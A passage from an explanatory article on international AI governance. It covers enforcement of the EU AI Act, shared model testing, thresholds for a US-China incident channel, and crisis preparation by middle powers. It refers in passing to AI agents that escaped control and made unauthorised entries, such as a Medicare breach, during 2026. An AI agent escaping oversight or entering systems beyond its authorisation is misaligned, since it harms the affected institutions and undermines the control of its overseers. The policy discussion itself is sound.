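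American pressure is the main obstacle, as it would be for a jointly built model. A group of 20 or 30 governments would be easy to divide. The United Arab Emirates, for example, wants American chips for its data centres and would find it hard to refuse an exemption from export controls. A smaller group built around the EU might hold together better, since the EU has already passed its law and withstood some American pressure over it.

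Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, thinks a global agreement is the wrong place to start. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that it would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing the EU's existing legislation and laws against hacking. He believes the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

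Spielkamp is right that the Commission needs nobody's permission to enforce the AI Act. But the largest fine OpenAI could face under the Act in 2026 falls well short of billions, and hacking laws are poorly suited to escaped agents. Most of the other signatories have no law like the AI Act to enforce, so his advice is of little use to them until they pass one.

Shared testing would provoke Washington less. Developers have good reason not to hand a model without safeguards to 20 governments, but they might give it to one team that all 20 trusted. At the Paris meeting Burnham offered the expertise of the British institute. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted countries to exchange more information on assessing risks but said that they could monitor models in different ways. Her reservation would be much less of a problem for a shared laboratory than for a common law, because each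 government could draw its own conclusions from the same results. The US government could still delay access to American models, so the team might start with open-weight ones.

Outside states could also write the definitions that the US-China incident channel lacks, much as Ireland drafted its nuclear bargain before the superpowers wanted one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo suggests a lower threshold that would include an agent's unauthorised entry into a website.

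The difference matters to outside states because, under Chan's threshold, a government would not be told about a case like the Medicare breach, in which the agent did little damage. Countries that host no frontier developer are more likely to suffer from an escaped agent than to be responsible for one, so they should want the lower threshold. They would have a better chance of getting it if they proposed a text before the two powers settled on something else. The September statement is too vague to serve as that text because it does not define a serious incident.

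### Before or after a crisis

Many people expect governments to accept binding rules only once AI has done great harm across borders. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council predicts that deadly mistakes with military AI will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The record so far mostly supports him. The test ban of 1963, for example, came only after the *Lucky Dragon* and the Cuban missile crisis. There were many breaches in the summer of 2026 but no deaths, and the governments have responded mainly with statements and voluntary promises.

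Shared international practice could gradually become law, but only if governments with power over AI companies, or over markets the companies need, write it into their own laws. If testers in several countries use the same methods, and companies get used to reporting incidents, legislators can later make these practices compulsory without much resistance. Chatham House leans towards this hopeful view, suggesting that middle powers may be creating the tools and networks they need to coordinate. Developers' safety frameworks were voluntary until California made them compulsory, which it could do because the companies are based there.

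Both views lead to much the same preparations. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. The governments that signed the call could give one another, and the developers, a phone number for an official who is always on duty, so that no warning sits unread in a public inbox as OpenAI's did in Australia. This would cost very little and not need Trump's approval.

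Outside states would also need to decide in advance what to ask for. In a serious emergency, they would depend on the US government to order an American developer to shut down its agents. The US and China might then agree on new rules within days, leaving other countries little time to propose their own.
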